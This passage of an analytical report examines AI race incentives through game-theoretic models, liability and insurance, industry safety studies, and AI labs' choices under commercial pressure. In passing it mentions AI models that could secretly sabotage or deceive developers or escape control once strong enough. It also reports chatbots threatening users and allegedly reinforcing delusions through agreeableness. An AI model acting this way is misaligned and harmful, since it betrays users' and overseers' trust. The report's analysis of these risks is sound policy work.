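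Labs act on the prize they expect to win. If investors and executives wrongly believe that the winner will take most of the world economy, they will race as hard as they would if it were true. In these models, hype about profits can therefore raise the danger even if the technology stays the same.

### Assumed numbers and safety audits

Gan chose these figures rather than estimating them from the behaviour of real labs. The 75 percent risk is an assumption, and Gan set κ so that three racing labs would put exactly half of their compute into capability research. We therefore can't use the model to learn whether competition for a prize is what makes labs move fast, only how strong the competition would have to be if labs moved that fast despite a 75 percent risk.

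The results differ greatly in a milder scenario that starts from 25 percent. A common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe to 3.8 percent, and a racing lab's hurdle is 1.7 percent a month, about seven times the common rule's. Removing the contest for the prize closes 69 percent of the gap between the race and the common rule, compared with 91 percent in the main scenario. These shares depend on which cause Gan removes first. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65 percent of the gap in the main scenario and 44 percent in the milder scenario.

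If the risk is below about 12 percent, according to Gan, impatience and indifference to other labs' losses are enough to make labs use more than half of their compute for research, so competition isn't needed to explain their speed. The median estimate in surveys of AI researchers is lower, at 5 to 10 percent. But those surveys did not ask about a world in which labs rush through this period, where the risk should be higher.

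Gan also tests whether better safety work would slow the race. If auditors made every lab spend 25 percent of its compute on safety instead of 5 percent, the labs would raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety spending would lower the probability to about 4 percent. If audits instead made safety research more productive, labs would again speed up, which would cancel between a quarter and a third of the benefit.

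Gan concludes that the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for audits but doesn't limit speed, will not slow the race. Audits could still be well worth having, since a fall of 21 percentage points is large. They make each month of the race less dangerous but don't reduce what a lab gains by getting ahead.

### When greater danger doesn't slow a race

One might expect companies to stop racing if the danger became large enough. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they would not. Two players are each deciding whether to deploy AGI. Let V be its value, I the cost of deploying it, q the probability that it is safe, and D the damage that an unsafe one does to each player. If the leader takes the whole prize, the payoffs are:

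leader: q × V − (1 − q) × D − I

follower: −(1 − q) × D

Both players lose the same amount in a catastrophe, so the term containing D cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is therefore better whenever V is greater than I ÷ q, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose that I is 1, q is 80 percent and D is 10. Each player prefers to lead once AGI is worth more than 1.25, but deploying it has a positive expected value only if it is worth more than 3.75. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. If AGI is worth 3, for example, the leader can expect to lose 0.6 by deploying it, but the follower can expect to lose 2, so both rush to lead. Raising D to 100 leaves the lower limit at 1.25 but raises the upper limit to 26.25, so greater danger widens the range in which players deploy an AGI they expect to harm them.

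A lab that thinks its own methods are safer than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. If it puts its chance of success at 80 percent and its rival's at 70 percent, winning the race lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. If D is 10, that reduction is worth 1 to the lab, which equals the cost of deployment, so the lab would deploy even an AGI that earned it nothing. Greater fear of a catastrophe makes such a lab go faster. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic reasoned in much this way, though they cannot all have been right that they were the safer choice.

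Tan's result depends on the strong assumption that if one player holds back, the other will deploy at once. The follower's payoff therefore includes the full risk of catastrophe, and waiting makes nobody safer. Tan defends this assumption by distinguishing a race already under way from one that has yet to begin. Tan discusses an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players choose before the race starts and can cooperate stably if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first.

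### Sharing the prize

If a large prize makes labs race, making it smaller or sharing it should slow them down. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2019) proposes sharing it by having AI firms promise in advance to donate, for the broad benefit of humanity, a large part of any profits too large to earn without a breakthrough that transforms the economy. Since most firms think such profits unlikely, the promise would cost them little when they made it.

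The proposal was mainly about fairness, but Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, show that it could also make a race safer. They add the clause to the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where it works by lowering enmity. If firms pledge a share t of the prize, and regard seeing it donated as a fraction d as bad as a disaster, the clause multiplies enmity by:

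(1 − t) ÷ (1 − t × d)

If firms pledge half of the prize and d is one half, enmity falls by a third. In the two-team race where each team knows both teams' capabilities, this lowers the chance of disaster from 67 to 52 percent. The clause has no effect if firms regard the donation as no better than a disaster, so its effect depends on which causes receive the money.

Bova and colleagues found that firms often gain by signing the clause, because the extra safety is worth more to them than the profits they give up. They gain most in the most dangerous races. The clause could take effect only after every competitor has signed, so that no firm could leave the sacrifice to others. Firms would rarely want to withdraw once they learned how capable their rivals were.

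Nobody can be sure that the winner would pay, because the clause applies only to a company that has become extraordinarily rich and perhaps powerful enough to ignore a court. The clause also does not reduce the parts of the prize that a company cannot donate, such as military power or a place in history.

Tan finds that the prize would have to be divided almost equally to close the suicide region completely. With D at 10 in the example above, the follower would need 40 percent, and with D at 100, 49 percent. Tan treats the windfall clause as a way to do this, but the clause would give money to humanity broadly, not to the losing competitor. If the winner gave half the prize to charities that neither player cared about, each player would still prefer to lead once AGI was worth more than 2.5.

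Another remedy is to penalize only whoever deploys an unsafe system, since that penalty would not cancel out when a player compares leading with following. Tan calculates that the penalty would have to be twice D, which for a global catastrophe is more than any company or country could pay. A smaller penalty would still narrow the suicide region.

### Two kinds of openness

Openness increases the danger in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, but Gan finds that it could slow a race as much as a common rule would. The results differ because different things are open. Armstrong's teams learn how strong their rivals are but keep their methods secret. In Gan's ideal form of open source, every lab publishes its discoveries immediately, so no lab can get ahead. Because each lab's research also moves the whole industry forward, the lab bears the full hazard of what it adds.

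Real open-source releases fall far short of this ideal, because they often come months late and labs keep their best research private. Published discoveries also reach foreign competitors, whom Gan leaves out.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) points out that knowing rivals' strength can either increase or reduce danger. Competitors that discover they are nearly level cut corners to get in front, while those that discover they are far apart compete less. The first effect is very strong in Armstrong's model because the slightest lead guarantees victory. When luck also plays a large part in who wins, cutting corners helps a competitor less, and making competitors' strength public is usually safer than keeping it secret.

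Openness also lets competitors reward each other's restraint. The teams in Armstrong's model can't do this because they choose their safety level only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. If a firm can develop a stronger model in secret before releasing it, it can build a larger lead before its rival notices, which makes an understanding to go slowly harder to keep.

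### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Many people who think a race is unavoidable describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes this. Suppose that winning safely is worth 1 to a lab, losing to a safe rival is worth −1 and a catastrophe is worth −9. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if anyone builds the AI, and that each lab has an even chance of winning if both build it. The table gives the payoff to one lab.

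| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Lab pauses | 0 | −2.6 |
| Lab builds | −1.0 | −1.8 |

The lab should match its rival's choice to build or pause. If the rival pauses, the lab would run an avoidable risk by building. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all help and will otherwise settle for rabbits. Both labs pausing is a stable outcome, and so is both labs building, because neither lab gains by switching alone.

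The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if the danger is small enough to make building worthwhile against a rival that has paused. With a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, for instance, building would be worth 0.5. The game changes when the chance of catastrophe passes:

W ÷ (W + D)

Here W is the value of winning and D is again the harm from a catastrophe. The threshold is 50 percent if W and D are equal, 10 percent if D is nine times W, and 1 percent if D is 99 times W.

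The right-hand column of the table shows Tan's case, in which the rival is certain to build. A catastrophe then takes 1.8 from the lab's payoff whether the lab builds or pauses, so the loss doesn't affect its choice. In the left-hand column, where the rival pauses, the lab faces that loss only if it builds. Tan is therefore right about a lab that is sure its rival will build, but the size of the danger matters a great deal to a lab that thinks its rival might pause.

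Labs may weigh winning against catastrophe differently, however. A commenter on the essay noted that someone who expects AI to cure ageing may see winning as the difference between dying and living almost forever. On Bostrom's assumptions about lifespan, the threshold for a person who cared only about living longer would be 97 percent, so that person would be in a prisoner's dilemma at almost any level of danger.

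Racing can also change the payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country or company that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. One that races because its rival seems certain to do so may therefore be helping to push that rival into racing.

### Getting both sides to stop

Even if two AI labs would both like to pause, each needs to know that the other has paused. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* (2026) with this exchange and ask how quickly a lab would have to learn that its rival had paused.

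In the two-firm model, stopping is permanent and the danger ends only when both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately what the other does, both stop after a limited amount of further development. If each firm learns what the other has done only after a long delay, a firm that stops first falls behind for a long time while the danger continues. Racing forever can then be stable, and it leads to certain disaster. Fast enough monitoring rules this out, though each firm would still prefer to stop second.

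Trust matters as well as monitoring. If each firm thinks the other would quite likely never stop, both race until disaster, even if each would have stopped. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop immediately or race to disaster. Labs that describe their rivals as reckless could therefore make an agreement harder to reach, whether or not the description is fair.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can pause and start again. Danger begins when the leading firm gets ahead of a safety threshold, which rises steadily as researchers learn more. The firms race when the danger is low, and may either race or let safety research keep up when it is intermediate. When it is high, racing at full speed forever is no longer stable. Contrary to Tan's result, greater danger deters firms here, because a firm that slows down can expect its rival to respond and so protects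 its own future profits. Faster progress in safety research also makes restraint easier, since firms that wait for it give up less.

The disagreement is about whether restraint by one lab can lead to restraint by another. If labs can see each other's work, change course and expect to be around long enough to benefit, then a serious danger gives them a selfish reason to slow down. If one deployment decides the outcome and the rival may be only days away, Tan's model fits better. A race could also begin under the first set of conditions and end under the second.

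### What the models leave unmeasured

Nobody has used these models to estimate how much care a real lab gives up when the prize grows. Researchers could estimate some of the inputs. For example, they could get a rough value for κ from how much market share labs gained by releasing a model a month before a rival. Other inputs are much harder to estimate. Nobody knows the critical number of firms for today's industry, because it depends on how executives weigh the destruction of their company against the chance to dominate a very valuable market. A company can lose only what it owns, so the loss it considers may be a small fraction of the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

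Each lab in the models is also a single player that pursues its own gain. Real labs have investors who want a return, researchers who may resign, and founders who say they joined the race to make it safer. Some of the models fit governments at least as well as companies, and a government may want to win for reasons that a windfall clause could not affect.

Most importantly, safety only slows labs down in these models. In Armstrong's model, teams lose a point of speed for every point of safety, and in Gan's, labs ignore customer revenue when choosing how fast to go. A real company may lose sales if its product fails, or be sued if someone gets hurt. If customers pay more for AI they can trust, some precautions could help a lab win.

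## Can customers, courts and investors make companies safer?

A bank will soon stop paying for a chatbot that misinforms its customers about their loans, and a profitable AI company can spend more on preventing such mistakes than a struggling one. If effects like these are strong enough, commercial success could make AI safer. Nobody has measured whether it does, but researchers have studied airlines, factories, nuclear plants and car inspections, where commercial pressure has sometimes improved safety and sometimes harmed it.

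### Precautions that sell

Some precautions protect customers and everyone else at once. A lab guards a trained model's files because a rival could copy them, and the same security keeps them from terrorists. A company that gives an AI agent access to its accounts wants the agent to follow instructions and do nothing else, and people who fear losing control of AI want the same. Training models on people's judgments, which began as safety research, also helped to sell ChatGPT.

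Customers don't demand other precautions. If a lab spends three months checking whether a new model would secretly sabotage its developers, customers get the model three months later and may notice no difference. A profitable lab can afford such checks more easily, but its customers give it little reason to do them.

### Who pays for a safer chatbot?

Most companies that use AI pay a provider such as OpenAI for access to a model. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) works out how much the provider and its business customers would spend on safety if they cared only about profit. Tsoy's example is travel agencies whose chatbots all run on the same model. A chatbot might give someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would cost the agency money or damage its reputation. Safety training makes such accidents rarer. The provider can do some of it once for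 all the agencies, and each agency can add more with its own data.

The provider first decides how much safety training to do, and then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies decide how much training to add and compete for customers. An agency whose chatbot causes fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more holidays, partly by taking customers from the other agencies. Those captured sales are a gain for the agency but not for the industry. The agency therefore gains more from extra safety than the industry does, by a factor of:

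(2 + γ(m − 2)) ÷ (2 − γ)

Here m is the number of agencies, and γ measures how alike their products are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With five agencies and a γ of one half, the factor is about 2.3. If doubling the safety training halves the avoidable accidents, each chatbot gets 53 percent more training than the amount that would maximise the industry's profit, and causes about a third fewer avoidable accidents than it would with that amount.

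But competition also reduces each agency's sales, and a smaller business gains less from a safer chatbot. On the same assumptions, going from two agencies to five lowers the safety training behind each chatbot by about 17 percent. The five agencies still spend more on safety than they would if they coordinated their spending to maximise joint profit.

The provider may spend too little on safety. In the main version of the economic model, it pays nothing for accidents, though it can charge a higher fee for a safer AI model. The agencies keep part of the benefit when they negotiate the fee, so the provider earns only a fraction of what its safety work is worth. If it charges a flat subscription, gets half of the gains, and has to quadruple its safety data to double their usefulness, it does only a quarter of the safety training that would maximise the industry's profit. If the agencies do any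 safety training of their own, they make up the difference, but at greater expense.

In this model, a minimum safety standard never lowers the total amount of safety training, and larger fines for accidents raise it. Very strict rules could lead the agencies to give up AI or the provider to leave the market.

Tsoy's analysis covers ordinary errors, such as toxic replies and bad advice, and explicitly leaves out catastrophes. It also assumes that AI doesn't let one firm drive out the others, which a lab in a race hopes to do. An agency can make up for a careless provider only where it understands the problem. It can train a chatbot to avoid legal advice, but it can't find out whether the underlying model would deceive its own developers. For such dangers, the provider's weak incentive is probably the more relevant result.

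### The states' suits against OpenAI

Courts can make a provider pay for harm that the market does not penalize. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI. The states filed separately, but their suits share lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states accuse OpenAI of breaking consumer protection laws in what prosecutors called a reckless pursuit of profit (AsiaOne, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*, 2026).

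*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports the states' allegations that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced people's delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violent attacks. OpenAI answered that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that states should make rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

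OpenAI has reason to take the suits seriously, because Meta settled similar claims about children's safety in August. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, puts the settlement at $18 billion, while *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* puts the states' winnings from Meta at $942 million. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, two months after Florida became the first state to sue it. That timing fits the view that liability makes companies safer, but bad publicity and the prospect of new laws also pushed OpenAI in that direction.

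Conditions favour a lawsuit here because the alleged victims can come forward, the harm is limited, and OpenAI still exists to pay damages. The states also accuse OpenAI of giving life to "cyberhacking agents", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Consumer protection law fits that complaint less well, because a hacker's victims may never have been OpenAI's customers.

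### Are richer companies safer?

Airlines are a good test of whether a company's finances affect its safety, because crashes are hard to hide and the records go back decades. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each airline's accidents each year with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) the year before. A margin one standard deviation higher, or 7.6 percentage points, was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. For a typical airline in the early 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

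That estimate is only 1.8 times its standard error, so chance remains a possible explanation. But the link grew stronger when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, which makes it less likely that good management explains both the profits and the safety. The link was clearest at the smaller airlines, and the largest showed no clear effect. Data on less serious incidents at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986 showed a similar pattern. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin went with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents, while among the largest airlines, the most profitable reported more. Rose suggests that federal inspectors may watch the largest airlines more closely and leave them less freedom to economise.

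In factories and other workplaces, debt seems to have a similar effect. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of 2,251 American firms, producing 43,721 yearly workplace records. When a firm's debt rose by one standard deviation, or about 22 percent of its assets, injuries the next year were 5.6 percent higher than average, and injuries that kept people off work were 6.5 percent higher. Future debt did not predict present injuries, so the injuries probably weren't causing the borrowing.

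Cohn and Wardlaw warn that this correlation is not strong evidence of cause, so they looked for events that changed firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent. In 2007 and 2008 some firms happened to have debts due when lenders stopped refinancing them. Changes in the oil price altered how much cash oil companies had for their other businesses, though that test included only 19 affected firms. The results were broadly consistent across the three tests, with injuries falling when firms had more cash and rising when they had less. A one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow lowered the injury rate by an estimated 8 to 12 percent.

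A firm short of cash may cut safety spending first because the benefits come slowly and are hard to show. New equipment costs money this year, but nobody can identify the accidents it prevented. AI labs face the same difficulty, so these studies support the idea that a well-funded lab will be more careful than a poor one, other things being equal.

### Investors who want results

Pressure to meet investors' expectations may make companies less safe. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied firms that just met or barely beat stock analysts' profit forecasts, since these firms are more likely than others to have strained to reach the target. The sample had 35,350 yearly workplace records from 868 firms between 2002 and 2011. Injury rates were 5 to 15 percent higher at firms that just reached the forecast, according to the researchers' own account, reposted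 on the blog Metroforensics (2017). *Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations, study says* (Magelssen, 2017), a press release from Ozel's university, reports a difference of roughly 12 percent.

These firms had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision, and had got more work out of each employee. Magelssen reported Ozel as saying that people forced to work harder may inadvertently ignore safety procedures. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that safety also deteriorates when a firm breaks the terms of a loan and its creditors press it to cut costs.

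Airlines show a similar pattern near their profit targets. BYU, a university in Utah, announced a study by a researcher named Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its goal, and became 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent that profits differed from the goal in either direction. This partly conflicts with Rose's results, since airlines that fell far short of their goals were also safer. The two studies may not contradict each other, because they cover different years and measure financial trouble differently, but together they cast doubt on any simple rule that richer companies are safer.

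Attention from investors may also make companies safer. In *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, Bradley, Mao and Zhang found that firms followed by more analysts had fewer injuries, invested more in safety and more often tied the chief executive's pay to it. Analysts who examine a company closely may notice bad practices, even if managers are tempted to cut corners to meet their forecasts.

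The amount of money an AI lab raises may matter less than what it has promised in return. A large sum with no deadline lets the lab pay for safety work, but if the money depends on a product launch in the spring, the lab has a reason to skip tests.

### Nuclear plants under competition

When regulators set electricity prices to cover a plant's costs, the owner of a nuclear reactor had little to lose if the reactor stood idle. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies that sold electricity at market prices. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared the reactors that were sold with those that weren't, before and after the sales. She found that safety improved at the sold reactors, although some policymakers had expected the new owners to neglect it. Those reactors had fewer malfunctions,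 fires and serious enforcement actions, exposed their workers to less radiation, and generated more electricity.

Once built, a nuclear reactor costs little to run and earns a great deal, so its owner has a strong reason to avoid any incident that would force a shutdown. In a summary of her research for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) stresses that this incentive works only if a regulator can shut unsafe plants. She also warns that it may fail at a plant near closure, whose owner has no future profits to protect.

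Her estimates were imprecise because such incidents are rare, and the improvement may not be real. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reanalysed unplanned emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered mistakes in the data and methods. The effect became much smaller, and when they left out 2008 and 2009, they could no longer distinguish it from zero. The safest reading is that competition did no measurable harm at these plants.

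Inspection may have done more good. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) reports that reactors had fewer safety incidents if their operating licences had taken longer to review, even after allowing for many other differences. Some reviews took longer because state governments chose to intervene, so long reviews weren't simply a sign of unusual plants.

### Customers who want a false result

Drivers in New York State have to get their cars tested for pollution, usually at a private garage. Drivers want their cars to pass, but it is other people who breathe the exhaust. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. Differences between the cars were very unlikely to explain this. The effect was larger for cars whose results a mechanic could most easily fake, for example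 by testing a cleaner car instead.

A garage that failed a car was more likely to lose the customer, and it could lose thousands of dollars a year of repair work. New garages, which had few regular customers, were the most lenient. Leniency increased with each extra competitor up to the sixth, though by less each time. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that testers fraudulently passed 20 to 50 percent of the cars that should have failed.

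Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests by fitting cars with devices that detected a laboratory test and changed how the car ran. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes models in which carmakers cheat more when they face fiercer competition.

### When does commercial pressure help?

Results seem to be better when buyers can see the danger and want to avoid it, when the firm pays for the harm, and when an outsider inspects.

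| Industry | Buyers see the danger and avoid it | Firm pays for harm | Outside inspection | Effect of commercial pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | No | Fully for shutdowns, partly for disasters | Constant | No measurable harm |
| Large airlines | Rarely | Mostly | Close | No clear effect of low profits on accidents |
| Smaller airlines | Rarely | Mostly | Probably less close | Lower profits, more accidents |
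| Workplaces | Workers see some of it | Partly | Occasional | Debt and profit targets, more injuries |
| Emissions testing | No, drivers want a pass | Rarely | Weak | More competitors, more false passes |

The best evidence comes from comparisons within a single study, because a handful of industries can't prove a pattern and they differ in many other ways. The link that Caskey and Ozel found between profit targets and injuries was weaker where a firm's insurance premiums for workers' injuries rose more steeply with claims. It was also weaker in industries with strong unions and among firms with many government contracts, which often require safety standards. Paying for harm and answering to outsiders both seem to restrain managers, even when they are under the same pressure from the stock market. Similarly, David Michaels, who led the Occupational Safety and Health Administration from 2009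 to 2017, told Congress that there is compelling evidence that strong standards and inspections prevent injuries.

The evidence about buyers is more limited. Electricity customers couldn't tell how safe the reactors were, yet the reactors stayed safe. Airline passengers care a lot about crashes, but Savage, an economist who studies transport safety, points out that airlines rarely compete on safety, which he blames on market failures. Buyers may matter most when they want the dangerous product, as the drivers did.

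### How well does AI meet the conditions?

Buyers of AI notice some flaws quickly. A programmer notices when the code doesn't run, and a lawyer who checks a citation finds out if the case doesn't exist. But buyers can't see a flaw that appears once in a million conversations, or one that would appear only if the system had much more power. Some buyers also prefer the riskier product. If the eight states are right, users liked the agreeable manner that harmed some of them. A business may likewise choose the AI agent that asks for permission least often.

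Labs pay for some of the harm they do, as the suits against OpenAI show, but they are less likely to pay when the victims have no dealings with them. A hospital that loses its records to a hacker may never learn which model the hacker used. If it does, it still has to persuade a court that the lab, not the hacker, should pay. The lab may also point to the company that built the product, since several firms share responsibility in the AI business.

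Inspection of AI labs is improving from a low base. The British AI Security Institute can test models, and the US government showed in June 2026 that it could order a lab to suspend its models. The White House Accord of September 2026 provides for audits. Nuclear regulators go further by stationing inspectors at every American reactor. As with New York's garages, auditors will be under pressure to find nothing wrong if labs can choose them and take their business elsewhere after a bad report.

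AI therefore meets the conditions fairly well for errors that annoy customers, less well for misuse, and badly for a loss of control. Even where the older studies apply, the effects they found are modest. If pressure from investors raised the risk of an AI catastrophe by 12 percent, the same proportion by which injuries were higher at firms that just met their forecasts, a 10 percent risk would become about 11 percent. Nobody knows whether that proportion would apply to AI, and it may be much larger for a danger that neither customers nor courts can penalise.

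Everyday accidents can also be a misleading guide to disasters. In 2005 an explosion at a BP refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers, and federal investigators partly blamed cost-cutting. A separate panel led by the former secretary of state James Baker found that BP had taken its declining injury rate as a sign that its refineries were safe. That rate mostly reflected falls and similar accidents, which have little to do with the risk of an explosion. In the same way, a lab could reduce its models' everyday mistakes and please its customers, but learn little about whether a much stronger model would stay under control.

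### Why nobody prices a catastrophe

Suppose a lab is worth $1 trillion and a precaution would lower the chance of a disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Suppose also that courts would make the lab pay for all the damage, up to its entire value. The table shows the most that the precaution would be worth to the lab and to society.

| Harm done by the disaster | Worth to society | Worth to the lab |
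|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $50 million | $50 million |
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| $10 trillion | $50 billion | $5 billion |
| $100 trillion | $500 billion | $5 billion |

Liability works perfectly in this example until the harm exceeds what the lab is worth. Beyond that point, a worse disaster gives the lab no more reason to prevent it, because the lab can't lose more than it has. A poorer lab reaches this limit sooner, so one worth $10 billion would spend at most $50 million on the precaution, however terrible the disaster. Liability therefore gives a lab more reason to prevent disasters as its value grows, although a lab worth $1 trillion would still ignore nine tenths of the harm in the third row.

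Customers and courts can punish a company for a disaster only if people survive it. When an airline crashes a plane, it loses bookings from people who read about the crash, and other airlines learn from the investigation. If the first serious failure of an advanced AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to switch to a safer brand, award damages or learn from the failure.

Share prices also don't reflect the risk of human extinction, because an investor who expected it could bet against AI companies but would not live to collect. Owners and executives have a personal reason to prevent a disaster that would kill them, but that reason doesn't grow with the number of other people at risk unless they care about those people for reasons other than money.

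### Could insurance or strict liability price part of it?

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was not careless. This would help people harmed by AI, who would otherwise have to show what a careful lab would have done differently, often without access to the lab's records. It would also give a lab a reason to look for precautions that no court has yet thought of. In Gan's race model, the probability of catastrophe fell from 75 to 33 percent when each lab took account of all the hazard from its own research, even though the labs still competed. An ideal liability rule might have a similar effect, but under an ordinary one a lab cannot pay more than its assets are worth.

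Compulsory insurance can raise that limit for a small lab and make the lab pay before anything goes wrong. Suppose the law required every lab to carry $100 billion of cover, and an insurer put the yearly chance of a total loss at 1 percent. The premium would be about $1 billion, plus the insurer's costs. A lab that halved the risk would save $500 million a year, so it would have good reason to let the insurer's engineers in. But if the actual harm would be $10 trillion, halving the risk would be worth $50 billion a year to society, and the lab's saving would be only 1 percent of that.

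The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what nuclear operators owe after an accident. Each reactor's owner buys private insurance, and after a serious accident the owners of all the other reactors contribute too. Together these sources cover about $16 billion. The shared fund gives each owner a reason to care how its competitors run their plants. AI labs could set up a similar fund, but only a handful of labs would share the bill, compared with the owners of more than 90 reactors.

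Insurance premiums have probably done little to make nuclear reactors safer. When the law required $160 million of private insurance, a reactor's premium averaged about $800,000 a year. Insurers could cut the premium by up to 20 percent for a good record or raise it by up to 30 percent for a bad one. The largest penalty was therefore about $240,000 a year, less than a large reactor earns in a day. The cost of a shutdown gave owners a much stronger reason to be careful.

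AIER's *Nuclear Power* (2026), from a free-market research institute, argues that the limit on liability left a federal agency to set the safety standards, and that the agency's caution has made plants needlessly expensive. It proposes letting private insurance and the market decide how safe a plant should be. Removing the limit would make owners bear more of the cost of a disaster, but only up to what they own. Insurers set prices from records of past losses, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. Two competent insurers might disagree a hundredfold about the risk, and the labs would buy from whichever charged less.

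The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a way round the limit on what a lab can pay. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, a court would make the lab pay for the disaster it risked as well as for the harm it did. The extra damages would be:

expected harm too large to compensate ÷ chance of an accident small enough to compensate

Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, an expected harm of $100 million. If it also carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a smaller accident of the same kind, the extra damages for that accident would be $100 billion. A large lab could pay that, and the prospect of doing so would make it count the full $100 million when deciding whether to release the model.

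American courts would have trouble awarding such a sum, because the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for the actual harm. A legislature might change the law on damages, but the constitutional limit would remain. Judges would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, based on competing testimony from experts hired by the lab and its victims.

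The proposal works best for dangers that cause smaller harms first. If a model helps an amateur make a weak poison, that may be evidence that it could help someone make a much worse one, and a lab that has to pay damages for the weak poison will take more care to prevent both. But a system that behaved well until it was strong enough to escape control would cause no small accidents beforehand, so no court would ever have a case in which to make the lab pay for the risk.

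## What have AI companies done when profit and safety conflicted?

AI companies now have their own record of behavior under pressure, which is more direct evidence than studies of airlines and garages. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, they have repeatedly had to choose between a precaution and a faster or more profitable product, and have usually explained their choices in public.

### Hurried launches and a promise of compute

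Google announced its chatbot Bard on February 6, 2023, and Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing the next day. The *New York Times* later reported that a Microsoft executive had told colleagues it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. Within days of its launch, Bing's chatbot had threatened some users and told a reporter that it loved him. Microsoft said that very long conversations confused the model, and it limited conversations to five questions each.

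Bloomberg reported that members of an internal review team at Google judged that Bard was not ready. The manager who received their assessment said she had told senior leaders about the risks, who chose a limited experimental launch with extra guardrails. Neither chatbot could do much more than talk, so the harm was small, but both companies had moved faster because a rival had succeeded.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team studying how to control AI much smarter than people. Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never gave it close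 to 20 percent. Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it would soon have meant little, because it covered only the compute secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's capacity had tripled every year after that, as its compute spending does now, the full amount promised would have equalled about 2 percent of the company's capacity by July 2025.

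In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models for dangers, compared with months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that some of that model's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI responded that it had automated many of its tests and struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation saves time, but it helps most with dangers that testers already know to look for.

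### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had promised more than its rivals. In September 2023, it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability. Anthropic dropped this commitment in the version that replaced those rules on February 24, 2026.

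Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but longer studies had not shown that it was high. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. No single company could provide some of the safeguards it would eventually need, such as protecting a model's files from the most capable foreign intelligence services.

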